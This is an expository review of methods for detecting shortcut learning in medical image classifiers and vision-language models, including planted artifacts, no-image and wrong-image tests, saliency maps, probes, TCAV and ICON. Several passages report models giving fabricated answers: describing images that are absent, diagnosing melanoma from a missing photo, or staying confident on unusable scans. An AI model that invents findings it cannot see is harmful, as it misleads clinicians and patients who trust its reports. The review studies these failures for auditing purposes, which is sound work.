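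Networks can also get information from the outline of a mask. Sourget and colleagues ran a second experiment on 1,345 eye photographs, some from patients with glaucoma. Doctors diagnose glaucoma partly by comparing the optic disc with the hollow at its centre, called the cup. The size of the disc alone is not a sign of the disease. At first, the results suggested that the networks relied on the disc, as intended. Networks trained and tested on the disc alone had an AUC of 0.78, compared with 0.58 for those trained and tested on everything but the disc.

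The researchers then enlarged the masks slightly for only one of the two groups, the healthy eyes or the eyes with glaucoma. The AUC of the networks trained on discs alone rose to 1.0 at the smallest enlargement, although the cups and discs had not changed, so the networks were responding to the size of the visible area. A mask that follows an organ's outline still reveals the organ's size and shape even when it hides everything inside. Masking can therefore show that a model uses the right part of an image without showing that it uses the right feature there.

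### Changing one attribute

A *counterfactual edit* changes one property of an input and holds the rest fixed. For example, Xing and colleagues used a generator to redraw chest X-rays as if the beam had come from the opposite direction.

In *Evaluating Shortcut Utilization in Deep Learning Disease Classification through Counterfactual Analysis*, Vigneshwaran, Stanley and colleagues (2026) edited a network's internal activations instead of its input images. They used brain scans of 835 people from nine sites, 426 of whom had Parkinson's disease. They trained one network to detect the disease and a second, generative model to estimate how the site and the patient's sex affect the first network's activations. They could then calculate what the activations in the layer before the output would have been without the site's influence, and compute the network's diagnosis from those.

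Removing the site reduced the AUC from 0.74 to 0.65, a loss of more than a third of the network's advantage over guessing. Removing sex changed the AUC by only 0.004. Vigneshwaran and colleagues conclude that the network used the site as a shortcut and did not use sex.

Removing information about the site may also remove information about the disease. Suppose that some sites had sicker patients than others. Activations that indicate the site would then also indicate how advanced the disease is, and removing them would lower the AUC even if the network had used only real signs of Parkinson's. The result for sex is a useful control because it shows that the procedure doesn't always damage the diagnosis. But information about nine sites may take up much more of the activations than information about two sexes, so removing it could cause more accidental damage. A stricter control would remove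 something that takes up as much of the activations as the site does but has no connection with the disease.

Researchers can also check image edits more directly. Sourget and colleagues describe RadEdit, an image editor that takes one mask for the area to change and another for the area to preserve. Masks suit a chest drain or a pacemaker, but age and scanner type affect the whole image, so researchers can check those edits with other classifiers. After an edit to age, the output of an age classifier should change, the outputs of classifiers for sex and scanner type should stay the same, and a radiologist should still see the same disease. These checks can miss changes to properties that nobody thought to test.

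### Planting an artifact

Nobody knows beforehand which features an ordinary medical model uses, so it is hard to tell whether a detection method's answer is correct. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a model on data in which they created the artifact themselves.

Won, De Neve and colleagues (2025), in *SpurBreast*, did this with real MRI scans from a collection of more than 900 breast cancer patients. Each scan has about 250 slices, and the task is to distinguish slices that show a tumour from slices that don't. For the training and validation data of one dataset, the researchers took all the tumour slices from patients scanned with a magnetic field of 1.5 tesla and all the tumour-free slices from patients scanned at 3 tesla. They used the validation data to choose the best version of each model. The test patients were a random selection in which field strength did not predict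 the label.

They made other datasets in the same way, each with a different attribute, and trained two kinds of network on each:

| Attribute that predicted the label in training | Validation accuracy of the two networks | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (400 training patients) | 75% and 76% | 77% and 81% |
| Magnetic field strength | 99% and 99% | 52% and 55% |
| Image upright or upside down | 100% and 100% | 52% and 52% |
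| Ethnicity | 85% and 81% | 72% and 71% |
| Menopause status | 85% and 71% | 71% and 69% |
| Type of surgery | 70% and 75% | 74% and 77% |

The networks relied almost entirely on field strength and on whether the image was upside down. Both results held when the researchers repeated the experiment ten times with different patients. According to Won and colleagues, people can't tell the two field strengths apart by looking at the images, so a radiologist inspecting the data would not have found the field-strength artifact.

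The last three rows show that networks don't always rely on a planted artifact, even when it predicts the label perfectly in training. The networks made much less use of ethnicity, menopause status and type of surgery, and the type of surgery seems to have had hardly any effect. Researchers who use planted artifacts to evaluate a detection method therefore need the test on unlinked data to establish what the network learned. Without it, they could fault a method for correctly reporting that the network ignored the type of surgery.

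The links in these datasets are also stronger than most links in hospital data. A method that detects a shortcut when the link is perfect may miss one when the link holds in 70% of cases.

### Changing how strongly a model encodes age

Removing an attribute is less informative when the attribute can be a real cause of disease, as age can, because even a model that used it properly may become less accurate without it. Brown and colleagues' shortcut testing addresses this by also measuring how errors are distributed among patients.

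Brown and colleagues trained networks with two outputs, one for the disease and one for the patient's age. A setting determines how the age output affects the shared part of the network. Training pushes the shared part to encode age more strongly when the setting is positive, and to learn activations from which age is hard to recover when it is negative. They trained 125 networks, five at each of 25 values of the setting.

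They then froze each network and trained a simple predictor of age on its activations to measure how much information about age the network contained. The best possible error was about 6.4 years, from a network trained only to predict age, and guessing the average age gave an error of 13.6 years. They also measured each network's unfairness by estimating how quickly its rates of correct detections and false alarms changed with age, which they called *separation*. If separation is *s*, performance changes by a factor of about e^(*s* × years), so a value of 0.02 means a change of about 22% per decade of age.

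Brown and colleagues take it as a sign of a shortcut if the networks that encode age more strongly also tend to be less fair. For effusion, they ran the test on three versions of the same data. A negative correlation in the table means that unfairness rose as the networks got better at predicting age.

| Training data | Correlation between error in predicting age and unfairness |
|---|---|
| Age gap widened to 11 years | −0.67 |
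| Original data, with a gap of about 3 years | −0.22 |
| Ages balanced | 0.12, not statistically significant |

The test thus gave a strong signal where the researchers had created a strong link and none where they had removed it. The experiment also shows why measuring age information alone isn't enough. Among networks that could predict age similarly well, to within 8.5 to 9.5 years, performance differed by an average of 1.6% per decade of age for those trained on balanced data and 47% for those trained on the data with the widened gap.

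When age is a real cause, researchers have to check what a model gains by encoding it more strongly. On the data with the widened gap, weakening the age information roughly halved the unfairness and reduced the AUC only slightly, so the strong encoding was doing more harm than good. On the original data, weakening it made the networks slightly fairer but less accurate, so someone has to decide whether the extra accuracy is worth the unequal errors. The test also found a shortcut when applied to race and enlarged hearts, but that case was easier because some of the networks were fairer than the original and just as accurate.

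The test can also suggest that unequal performance has another cause. In a set of skin photographs, patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the others, and the networks were much worse at recognising acne in older people. But changing the amount of age information had no statistically significant effect on this gap. Brown and colleagues suggest other explanations, such as acne looking different in older patients or the data containing too few examples.

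The acne result was only narrowly negative, though. Its correlation of −0.18 fell just short of statistical significance, while the −0.22 in the original effusion data was significant and counted as a shortcut. The test separates strong shortcuts from none, but it is less decisive about weak ones. It also assesses a way of training a model rather than a finished model, so a hospital that has bought a diagnostic system can't run it without the developer's help.

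### Removing the image altogether

A *vision-language model* takes an image and a written question and answers in words. The question may reveal part of the answer, so researchers can remove the image and see how often the model is still right. *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025), a Microsoft Research study, reported that leading models often answered medical questions correctly without the images.

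*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro on six benchmarks, three of them medical, with and without the images. The prompts were the same in both cases and didn't mention that the images were missing. Without the images, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average. They often described the missing image in detail, which is why the researchers call the behaviour a "mirage".

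That percentage includes lucky guesses. On yes-or-no questions, a model that scores 70% with images would keep 71% of its accuracy by guessing without them. MicroVQA, a benchmark of microscope images, has five options per question, so guessing gives 20%. GPT-5.1 scored 61.5% with images and 43.8% without them (456 of 1,042 questions). It therefore kept 71% of its accuracy but only 57% of its advantage over guessing, which is still a lot for a test of vision.

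When the researchers told GPT-5.1 that the image had been removed and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell in most categories. Benchmark designers who use this kind of prompt to find questions that can be answered without an image will probably miss some.

Asadi and colleagues took a language model with 3 billion parameters that cannot process images and trained it on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large benchmark of questions about chest X-rays. On new questions from the benchmark, it beat all the leading vision-language models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. The model had learned patterns in how the benchmark's questions and answer options go together, and the radiologists had not had 100,000 examples to learn them from.

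This result shows that ReXVQA scores are poor evidence of skill in reading X-rays, but it doesn't show how a model that receives the X-ray reaches its answer. If the question and the image both point to the right answer, a model may use either or both, and deleting the image reveals only that the question would have been enough. GPT-5.1 scored 18 percentage points higher on MicroVQA with the images than without them, so it must have used them for some questions. Asadi and colleagues also say they don't claim that models never use images.

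#### A cleaned benchmark

Asadi and colleagues propose a procedure called B-Clean to make benchmarks depend more on vision. They run every model being compared without images and discard each question that any of them answers correctly. They then test the models on the remaining questions, with images. This removed about three-quarters of the questions from each of the three benchmarks they cleaned.

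| Benchmark | Questions kept | GPT-5.1, before and after | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5% → 15.4% | 68.8% → 23.2% | 63.5% → 22.1% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medical) | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5% → 41.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% | 65.9% → 39.1% |
| MMMU-Pro (academic) | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0% → 67.1% | 81.0% → 72.8% | 68.0% → 68.2% |

Some of the discarded questions had no clues in their text. If three models guessed at random among five options, at least one would be right on 1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49% of the questions, and B-Clean would discard those.

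The procedure also makes the remaining questions unusually hard for the models that took part. GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on MicroVQA, below the 20% that guessing would give. It can score below chance because the cleaned set contains only questions it got wrong without the image, so whenever it repeats its earlier answer, it is wrong again. The low scores may mean that the models often rely on the text, or that they process the images but can't interpret them. Asadi and colleagues recommend using the scores only to compare the models that took part in the cleaning.

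### Giving the model the wrong image

Replacing the image with someone else's is a better test when the model does receive an image. *Detect Before You Leap* (2026) describes a model that was asked where a large mass on a medical scan originated. The model answered "the pituitary gland" whether it received the right scan, an unrelated picture or a blank one.

Lotfinia and colleagues systematically tested eight models whose weights are public. They asked yes-or-no questions about findings on chest X-rays, then replaced each X-ray with one from another patient. The new patient had either the opposite label for the finding, so the answer should change, or the same label, so the answer should stay the same. The same-label test shows how often a model changes its answer merely because the picture is different.

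Gemma-4-26B, a general-purpose model, changed 54% of its correct answers when the label was opposite and 22% when it was the same, so it was clearly using the image. LLaVA-Med-7B, a medical model, answered "yes" to every question whatever the X-ray showed. Mistral-Small-4-119B changed its answers about equally often in both versions, so its changes had little to do with the finding.

An unchanged answer is harder to interpret, since a model may have ignored the new X-ray or misread it. The study included a classifier that receives only the image, so it can't rely on the wording of a question. It still kept about 40% of its correct answers when the new X-ray had the opposite label. Much of what looks like ignoring the image may therefore be misreading it. On a balanced set of 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, while the models scored between 50% and 73%.

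*What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found a clearer failure in SlideChat, a model that answers questions about microscope slides of tissue. SlideChat answered 74.8% of 1,227 questions correctly with the slide and 74.4% without it, and giving it a slide from the wrong patient made no detectable difference either. The language model SlideChat is built on scored only 43.5% without the slides, barely more than the 40.7% from always choosing the most common answer letter. SlideChat must have gained the other 31 points from regularities in its training questions, so its developers had unintentionally trained it to ignore the slide.

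### Newer models

Recent models still answer many questions without images. *Do Pathology Vision-Language Models Truly See Pathology?* (2026) reports average scores without images of 46.9% for GPT-5.4 and 53.5% for Gemini 3 Pro on pathology questions. *HumanVQA* (2026) reports that GPT-6-Luna scored 88.4% on non-medical questions with the image and 54.3% without it.

The size of the drop depends on the model as well as the benchmark. *PathoJev* (2026) tested two versions of a pathology model on the PathVQA benchmark, and both scored about 95% with images. Without images, the smaller version fell to 62% and the larger only to 86%. The larger version may have dropped less because it is better at guessing from the text, not because it uses the images less.

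The same study also paired slides so that the same written statement was true of one and false of the other, which means guessing from the text can't help. A model that saw only the text had an AUC of 0.51, while both versions of the pathology model had 0.73, so the difference must come from the slides.

*One state, many questions* (Ge and Qiu, 2026) showed that the newest general-purpose models can read at least some medical images well. Claude Opus 5.5 picked out dead tissue in small tiles cut from microscope slides with an AUC of 0.97, and GPT-6 Sol did so with an AUC of 0.91. Ge and Qiu also tested two smaller open models on questions about areas of tissue. One scored 42% with the images and 49% with a blank image, and the other scored 54% with the images and 51% with a blank image.

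A model that does well on one task may not do well on another. When Ge and Qiu gave four leading models a small overview of a whole slide and six tiles from it, the models answered 58–66% of questions correctly, less than the 67% they would have scored by always choosing the most common answer.

### Why a model answers when there is no image

A missing image can also cause harm in a clinic, for example if an upload fails. In *Hearsay*, Vohra (2026) told three models that an image was attached when it wasn't, gave them a short description of the patient and asked for a diagnosis in a fixed format. GPT-5.4 invented diagnoses for every type of patient, and Gemini 3.1 Pro almost never did. Claude Opus 4.7 usually refused, but it diagnosed melanoma in 94 of 100 attempts when a 65-year-old white man asked about a "skin mole". When Vohra changed "mole" to "lesion", it refused every time. A test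 that used only one wording could have missed the problem or exaggerated it.

In *Beyond the Evidence Boundary*, Hao and Floresca (2026) tested whether the medical model MedGemma still gives a diagnosis when an image is too poor to use. They started with cases it had answered correctly and confidently, then gradually blurred the images or added noise until its rate of confident, correct answers was no better than always naming the most common condition. At that point, MedGemma still gave a diagnosis instead of choosing "don't know" in 16% to 100% of cases, depending on the dataset and the type of damage.

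Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace such behaviour to training. Standard training penalises a model according to how little probability it gives to the right answer. They prove that the best model that ignores images has an average penalty higher than the best model overall by exactly

I(A; V | Q),

which is the amount of information that the image V adds about the answer A once the question Q is known. If the questions nearly give the answers away, this quantity is close to zero, and training has little reason to favour a model that looks. The training data also always include the right image, so the model never learns what to do without it.

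Ahmed and colleagues therefore trained models on extra examples with blank or wrong images, where the correct response was to decline to answer. The models gave unsupported answers to 45–88% of such questions before this training and 3–18% afterwards. They no longer answered when the image was blank, and most of the remaining errors involved a wrong image of the right kind, such as another patient's chest X-ray. The training also made the models refuse some questions they should have answered. In four runs with one model, it refused between 3.5% and 25% of valid images.

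## Looking inside a medical model for the features it uses

Researchers who edit images to test a model need some idea of which feature to edit. Examining the calculations inside a trained network instead might reveal artifacts that nobody suspected. The most common methods either highlight the pixels that matter most to an answer or search the network's internal activations for a *concept*, a property that people can name and label, such as "chest drain".

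### Saliency maps

The simplest saliency maps find the pixels that most affect a model's output by using the *gradient*, the rate at which the output changes as a pixel gets slightly brighter. The computer runs the image through the network and records the score for, say, pneumonia. It then works backwards through the layers to calculate the rate for every pixel, and displays the sizes of these rates as a heat map. The importance of pixel *i* is

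|∂f / ∂xᵢ|,

where f is the score and xᵢ is the pixel's brightness. If the score were 3x₁ + 0.1x₂, the two pixels would have importances of 3 and 0.1. In a real network the rates vary from image to image, so each image has its own map.

Other methods refine this idea. SmoothGrad adds random noise to many copies of the image and averages their maps. Grad-CAM uses a late layer, where the network has condensed the image into a coarse grid, and shows which grid cells raise the score. Layer-wise relevance propagation divides the score among the activations in the last layer, then among those in the layer before, and so on until every pixel has a share.

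All these maps show where the important pixels are, but not what the network detects there. As with the masking experiments, a map can show that a network relies on the optic disc, but the network may be using only the disc's size. Some artifacts, such as the sharpness of the whole image, have no particular location for a map to highlight.

A map may also depend more on the image than on the network. *RoentMod* (2025), which presents a tool for editing chest X-rays, cites studies in which maps stayed nearly identical after researchers replaced a network's learned settings with random ones. Such maps may largely trace the edges in the image. Experts also have to look through many maps to recognise a shortcut, and a single map may not show it even if the model uses it consistently. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) therefore combined the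 maps of many images and found reliance on a shortcut that hardly affected accuracy.

MIT News' *How well do explanation methods for machine-learning models work?* describes a test by Yilun Zhou and colleagues, who weakened every link between images and their labels, then added one feature, such as a watermark, that any accurate network had to use. A good explanation method would have assigned nearly all the importance to that feature, but most barely reached 50%, the score expected from assigning importance at random.

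### Artifacts that nobody suspects

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether such methods would help an engineer who doesn't know that a model relies on an artifact. In one experiment, they trained networks to sort hand X-rays into five age categories and added a hospital's tag to the images of children who had not reached puberty. In other experiments, the artifact was a pattern of stripes or a blurred background.

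The researchers checked what each network had learned by adding the artifact to images the network had placed in other categories. They classed a network as relying on the artifact if more than 85% of these images moved to the artifact's category, and as normal if fewer than 10% did.

When the tag was in the image, the maps highlighted it both for networks that relied on it and for normal networks. The researchers compared each map with an ideal one that highlighted only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical. The similarity was 0.65 to 0.81 for the networks that relied on the tag and 0.46 to 0.61 for the normal ones. An engineer who saw a highlighted tag could easily have concluded, wrongly, that a normal network relied on it. The maps did not reliably reveal reliance on the blurred background, even when the researchers knew about it.

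An engineer who doesn't suspect the tag might look only at images without it. On those images, three of the four mapping methods produced maps for the two kinds of network with a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak on the researchers' scale. The maps differed, but an engineer usually has no normal network to compare with and would have to recognise from one set of maps that something was wrong.

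*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputed the general conclusion, arguing that some explanations may help detect unknown artifacts. It also proposed a way to score different kinds of explanation on the same scale. The two positions are compatible if maps contain differences that a computer can measure but a person wouldn't notice.

### Comparing maps statistically

*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* measures such differences with OSCAR, a method that uses three networks. In its chest X-ray experiment, the network under test learned to detect effusion from 10,000 images, and in all but 50 of them the patient's sex matched whether effusion was present. A baseline network learned the same task from images in which sex and effusion were unrelated, and a third network learned to predict sex.

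The researchers made a Grad-CAM map of every test image for each network. They divided the maps into regions, ranked the regions by average importance, and took each region's median rank across all the images to get one ranking per network. They then used the baseline's ranking to predict those of the tested network and the sex network, and correlated the parts it could not predict. A high value of this *partial correlation* means that the tested network and the sex network give more weight to the same regions in a way that the ordinary task doesn't explain.

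The partial correlation was 0.90 to 0.92 for one type of network and 0.76 to 0.80 for another, depending on how the researchers divided the images. It fell towards zero as they weakened the link between sex and effusion by adding exceptions to the training data. In a similar experiment with brain scans and Alzheimer's disease, it was 0.89. Clinicians generally can't tell a person's sex from a brain scan, so they would have been unlikely to spot this shortcut by looking at individual maps.

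OSCAR depends on the quality of the underlying maps, although the comparison with the baseline should remove flaws that affect all the networks alike, such as a tendency to trace edges. The images must also line up, so that a region shows the same part of the body in every patient. OSCAR can locate a shortcut that people can't see, but its main limitation is that someone must first suspect the attribute involved and have it on record for each patient.

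### Probes and concept activation vectors

A *linear probe* is a small classifier that multiplies each activation in one layer of a network by a weight and adds up the results to predict whether a concept is present. Researchers train the probe on images labelled for the concept and leave the network unchanged. If the probe works on new images, the layer contains information about the concept.

The probe's weights also define a direction in which the activations tend to move when the concept is present. This direction is a *concept activation vector*. A method called TCAV, short for "testing with concept activation vectors", uses it to estimate whether the concept influences the output. For each image, it calculates

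sensitivity = ∇f · h,

where h is the concept's direction and ∇f lists how fast the output changes with each activation. A positive result means that a small step in the concept's direction would raise the output. The TCAV score is the share of images with a positive result, and 0.5 means no consistent effect.

Adebayo and colleagues found that TCAV could reveal reliance on the tag and the stripes if someone tested for them, and that it raised fewer false alarms than saliency maps. It did not reveal reliance on the blur. If the artifact was not among the concepts tested, the scores for the other concepts did not indicate a problem.

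Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a model that identifies dog breeds. The scale ran from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). These are the median ratings of the model that relied on an artifact:

| What participants saw | Not told about possible artifacts | Told about them |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
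| Saliency maps (SmoothGrad) | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |

The explanations made people somewhat more cautious, but only those who had both a warning and the TCAV scores rejected the model.

#### Present but not used

A more basic problem with probes, which Brown and colleagues pointed out in their work on age, is that a network may contain information it doesn't use. For example, a layer might have two activations, one that measures signs of disease and one that measures whether there is a chest drain, and the network's output might be twice the first. A probe could then detect drains perfectly even though they have no effect on the output.

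TCAV is meant to solve this problem, and it would do so here if the drain's direction were exactly (0, 1), because the sensitivity would be (2, 0) · (0, 1) = 0. But if most images with drains also show disease, subtracting the average activations of images without drains from those of images with drains might give a direction such as (0.1, 1). The sensitivity would then be (2, 0) · (0.1, 1) = 0.2 for every image, so the TCAV score would be 1, the highest possible, even though the network ignores the drain.

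In the OSCAR experiments, a probe predicting patients' sex had an AUC of 0.92 on the activations of a network trained on the strongly linked chest X-rays, and 0.91 on those of the baseline network, which was trained on balanced data. The AUCs were nearly the same even though the first network's accuracy was only 26% in the group of patients it served worst and the baseline did substantially better. With another type of network, the AUC was 0.88 after training on the linked data and 0.76 for the baseline, but someone who saw only the 0.76 might still have suspected a shortcut.

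### Dividing a layer's variance among concepts

Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, argue that probes give misleading answers because they test one concept at a time. If a network uses patients' sex, a probe may also find income, because the two are correlated in the patients studied. Their method, ICON, analyzes all the labelled concepts together with the outcome the network is supposed to predict, and estimates how much of the variation in a layer's activations each one explains.

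ICON starts with two tables that have one row per image. One contains the layer's activations, and the other contains the concepts and the outcome. A technique called partial least squares finds a weighted combination of columns from each table so that the two combinations vary together as strongly as possible. It then subtracts what this pair accounts for and repeats the process on the remainder, stopping when a new pair would add less than 1% of the total association.

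ICON then divides the variance that each pair explains among the original concepts. It begins with the concept that has the largest weight and credits it with everything it can explain. The next concept gets credit only for what it adds, and so on down the list. The shares for a layer satisfy

share of concept 1 + … + share of concept q + share of the outcome + unexplained share = 1.

Here is a simplified example with made-up numbers and only one pair:

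| Variable, in order of weight | Variance it explains alone | Share under ICON |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 30% | 30% |
| Diagnosis | 12%, of which 2 points overlap with sex | 10% |
| Income | 10%, of which 9 points overlap with the others | 1% |
| Unexplained | | 59% |

Considered alone, income looks almost as important as the diagnosis. ICON reduces income's importance to 1% because sex and the diagnosis already account for nearly everything income could explain.

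The data can't determine which variable should get credit for the overlap. Rane and colleagues give it to the stronger variable because this reduces false alarms, but the rule could hide a real shortcut. If a marker and a disease almost always appear together in the audit images, and the disease has the larger weight, the disease will get most of the credit for anything the network does with the marker. An audit is therefore more informative if it includes many images in which the suspected artifact or the disease appears without the other.

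#### A test with a known answer

To test ICON's accuracy, the researchers generated small pictures of coloured shapes from 16 properties, such as a shape's position or colour. They also created 100 concepts, of which 15 influenced the pictures and 60 were only correlated with one of those 15. Because they controlled how the pictures were made, they could calculate how much of each layer's variance a concept caused.

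They trained 90 networks and compared ICON with seven other methods, including probes and two versions of TCAV. The measure of error was

½ × Σ |true share − estimated share|,

which is 0 for a perfect answer and 1 if all the importance goes to the wrong concepts.

| Layer | Error of ICON | Error of the best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Two before the output | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| One before the output | 0.22 | 0.39 |
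| Output | 0.15 | 0.14 |

Even at 0.22, ICON assigned more than a fifth of the importance to the wrong concepts, but the alternatives did considerably worse inside the network. Probe scores aren't shares of variance, which inflates their errors. That doesn't affect the comparison in the middle row, where the best alternative was a standard statistical method that does measure shares of variance.

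ICON's advantage came mainly from ignoring irrelevant concepts. When the correlation between an irrelevant concept and a relevant one rose from 0 to 0.6, the importance of the irrelevant concept grew by a factor of 8 to 12 under a linear probe, but by at most 1.2 under ICON.

#### An artifact that the network had never seen

The researchers then added a dark, circular border, like the view through a microscope, to photographs of skin lesions. They trained one network only on images without the border, so it could not have learned the border as a shortcut. They audited this network on nine image sets, each with the border on a larger share of the melanomas than the last. The linear probe still attributed up to 12% of the total importance to the border, and this figure rose as the border became more correlated with melanoma in the audit images. ICON attributed less than 1% to it in each of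 the last two layers.

The total covered 18 items (nine artifacts and nine diagnoses), so an equal share would have been about 5.6%. Compared with that share, the probe's result made an irrelevant border look like one of the more important features.

To check that ICON also detects the shortcut when a network has learned it, Rane and colleagues trained nine more networks with the border on 10% to 90% of the melanomas. ICON's estimate of the border's importance at the output rose from about 0% to 43% across the ten networks. Early layers contained information about the border whether or not the network had learned the shortcut. This information largely disappeared before the output in the clean network but remained in a network trained with the border on 40% of melanomas. Following a concept through the layers therefore helps show whether information present in early layers reaches the output.

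#### Brain scans and the unexplained share

ICON's results on real brain scans are harder to verify. One network distinguished binge drinkers from other people with 60% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. ICON attributed the network's output mainly to sex, and drinking explained almost nothing beyond what sex explained. When the researchers retrained the network on a subset of people in which sex and drinking were unrelated, its accuracy fell to 53%. This supports ICON's result, though training on fewer people may have contributed to the drop.

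Another network estimated people's ages with an average error of 2.9 years. A probe ranked employment status as the most important concept other than age, probably because older people are more likely to have retired. ICON, however, attributed about 77% of the variance in the network's estimates to actual age and less than 1% to the 30 other concepts combined, including employment status. About 22% remained unexplained.

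The unexplained share might come from an artifact missing from the list, or from a listed concept that the network represents in a way that a linear method can't capture. It might also include useful medical information. Some researchers hope that the difference between a person's estimated and actual age reveals unusually fast ageing of the brain. Actual age doesn't explain that difference, so the 22% could contain the signal they are looking for, an unlisted artifact, or both. In an earlier layer, some of the unexplained variation may not affect the answer.

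A small unexplained share wouldn't prove the list is complete either. If an unlisted artifact is strongly correlated with the disease or a listed concept, ICON will attribute the artifact's variance to that disease or concept. Rane and colleagues recommend following up ICON's findings with other tests, such as checking the model on data where the suspected concept is distributed differently.

### Following shortcuts through the layers

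Researchers can also attach probes that predict the disease itself to see how early in the network an answer becomes available. Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025), in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, did this with networks that detect pneumothorax. They measured a probe's confidence as |p − 0.5|, where p is its predicted probability of disease. They compared a network trained on ordinary X-rays with others whose training images of sick patients contained an added artifact.

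When the artifact was faint noise across the whole image, the probes were already far more confident in the earliest layers than those in the clean network. When it was a small square, most of the extra confidence appeared in later layers. Early layers respond to fine texture, while recognising a shape takes more processing, so the depth at which confidence rises might indicate what kind of artifact to look for.

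Boland and colleagues used this finding to design a repair. They trained a "teacher" network on a clean fifth of the data and a "student" on the rest, which contained the artifact. They penalised the student when its probes gave different probabilities from the teacher's. The table shows the share of sick patients detected with the artifact minus the share detected without it. A difference of 1.00 means the network found every sick patient when the artifact was present and none when it was absent.

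| Training | Noise | Square in a fixed place |
|---|---|---|
| Clean data | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Data with the artifact | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The same, with a teacher for the final output only | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| The same, with a teacher for five inner layers as well | 0.38 | 0.08 |

Guiding the inner layers made a large difference, which suggests that the shortcut develops there. The method doesn't require anyone to label the artifact throughout the main dataset, but someone still has to assemble a smaller set without it, which is difficult if the artifact is unknown.

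#### Real chest drains in MedCLIP

Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, applied the same kind of probe to naturally occurring artifacts. They attached 17 probes to the image-processing part of MedCLIP, a model trained on chest X-rays and medical text, and trained the probes to detect pneumothorax in the NIH collection. The final probe had an AUC of 0.840 for patients with chest drains and 0.812 for patients without them.

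This gap of 0.028 is much smaller than the 0.17 that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found, but the comparisons differ because Pedersen and colleagues also divided the patients without pneumothorax by whether they had a drain. Everyone in one group has a drain and nobody in the other does, so a model that only detected drains would have an AUC of 0.5 in both, and so no gap. The small gap is therefore weak evidence that MedCLIP doesn't rely on drains.

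The probes' confidence is also hard to interpret. It stayed low and similar for all groups until the 13th of 16 blocks of layers, then rose more for patients with pneumothorax than for those without. Pedersen and colleagues note that this matches the late rise Boland and colleagues saw with small squares. But a model that had learned the real signs of pneumothorax might show the same pattern, and the study had no clean network to compare it with. Among patients without pneumothorax, confidence was higher for those with drains. Since confidence was measured as |p − 0.5|, which is the same for probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, we can't tell from this whether the drain moved the probe's prediction towards disease or away from it.

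The drain labels are unreliable as well. People labelled the drains in patients with pneumothorax, but a network labelled them in everyone else. The network reported drains in 46% of the test images without pneumothorax, which seems high. The researchers looked closely at five images and found three wrong "no drain" labels. Five images are far too few to estimate the error rate, but such mistakes make the groups less distinct.

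### Finding an artifact, removing it and testing again

Reveal2Revise combines several of these methods and then checks the result by repairing the model. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025) describes it in four steps.

1. **Find a suspicious pattern.** For each image, the researchers calculate how much each activation contributes to the answer. Software groups images with similar patterns, and an expert looks at the unusual groups. In skin photographs, this revealed that a network used rulers as evidence of melanoma and plasters as evidence of harmless moles.
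2. **Label the artifact.** The researchers use a few examples to calculate a concept activation vector h. They then score every image by h · a, where a is its list of activations, and check the highest-scoring images by hand. The new labels give a better vector, and they can repeat the process.
3. **Suppress it.** They either retrain the network with a penalty for using the artifact or change its activations directly. The direct method replaces a with a − λh, choosing λ to bring the activation in the artifact's direction down to the average for images without it.
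4. **Test again.** They measure accuracy on clean images and on images where they have inserted the artifact into every class.

Unlike probes, TCAV and ICON, this method doesn't require anyone to name the artifact in advance, but an expert does have to recognise it when the software presents a group of images. Very common artifacts can escape notice because they don't look unusual. When the researchers added a burst of static to half the heart recordings of one disease, the affected recordings formed a group but didn't stand out as exceptions. The labelling step also found rulers and pacemakers that earlier annotators had missed, so it might help with errors like those in the drain labels.

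To test the repair, Pahde and colleagues added artifacts to between 10% and 20% of the training images in one class of each dataset. The table gives results for a version of the direct method that changes the activations only when the artifact seems to be present.

| Images and artifact | Accuracy on clean images, before and after | Accuracy with the artifact on every image, before and after |
|---|---|---|
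| Skin lesions, dark microscope border | 87% → 87% | 28% → 60% |
| Images of the digestive tract, timestamp | 97% → 97% | 60% → 92% |
| Chest X-rays, extra brightness | 81% → 81% | 42% → 76% |

Suppressing the artifact partly repairs the networks, and the improvement is also evidence that they had been using it. A group of similar images or an accurate probe shows only that a pattern exists in the network. If the network didn't use that pattern, suppressing it should not improve the answers on images with the artifact. If the vector had mixed the artifact with real signs of disease, suppressing it would probably have lowered accuracy on clean images too. Accuracy on clean images did fall when the researchers used a cruder version of the method, which changes the activations for every image, on another chest X-ray network.

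Comparing a repair with a deliberately wrong one gives stronger evidence that a method has found the right regions. The OSCAR researchers did this with a network that identified blond hair in photographs of faces and had learned to use gender as a shortcut. Reducing the influence of the regions OSCAR had linked to gender raised accuracy in the worst-served group from 21% to 75%, while applying the same adjustments to the wrong regions left it at 21% on average. On chest X-rays, the correct adjustments raised accuracy in the worst-served group only from 26% to 30% in one network and lowered it slightly in another, so this result offers little confirmation that OSCAR had found the right regions there.

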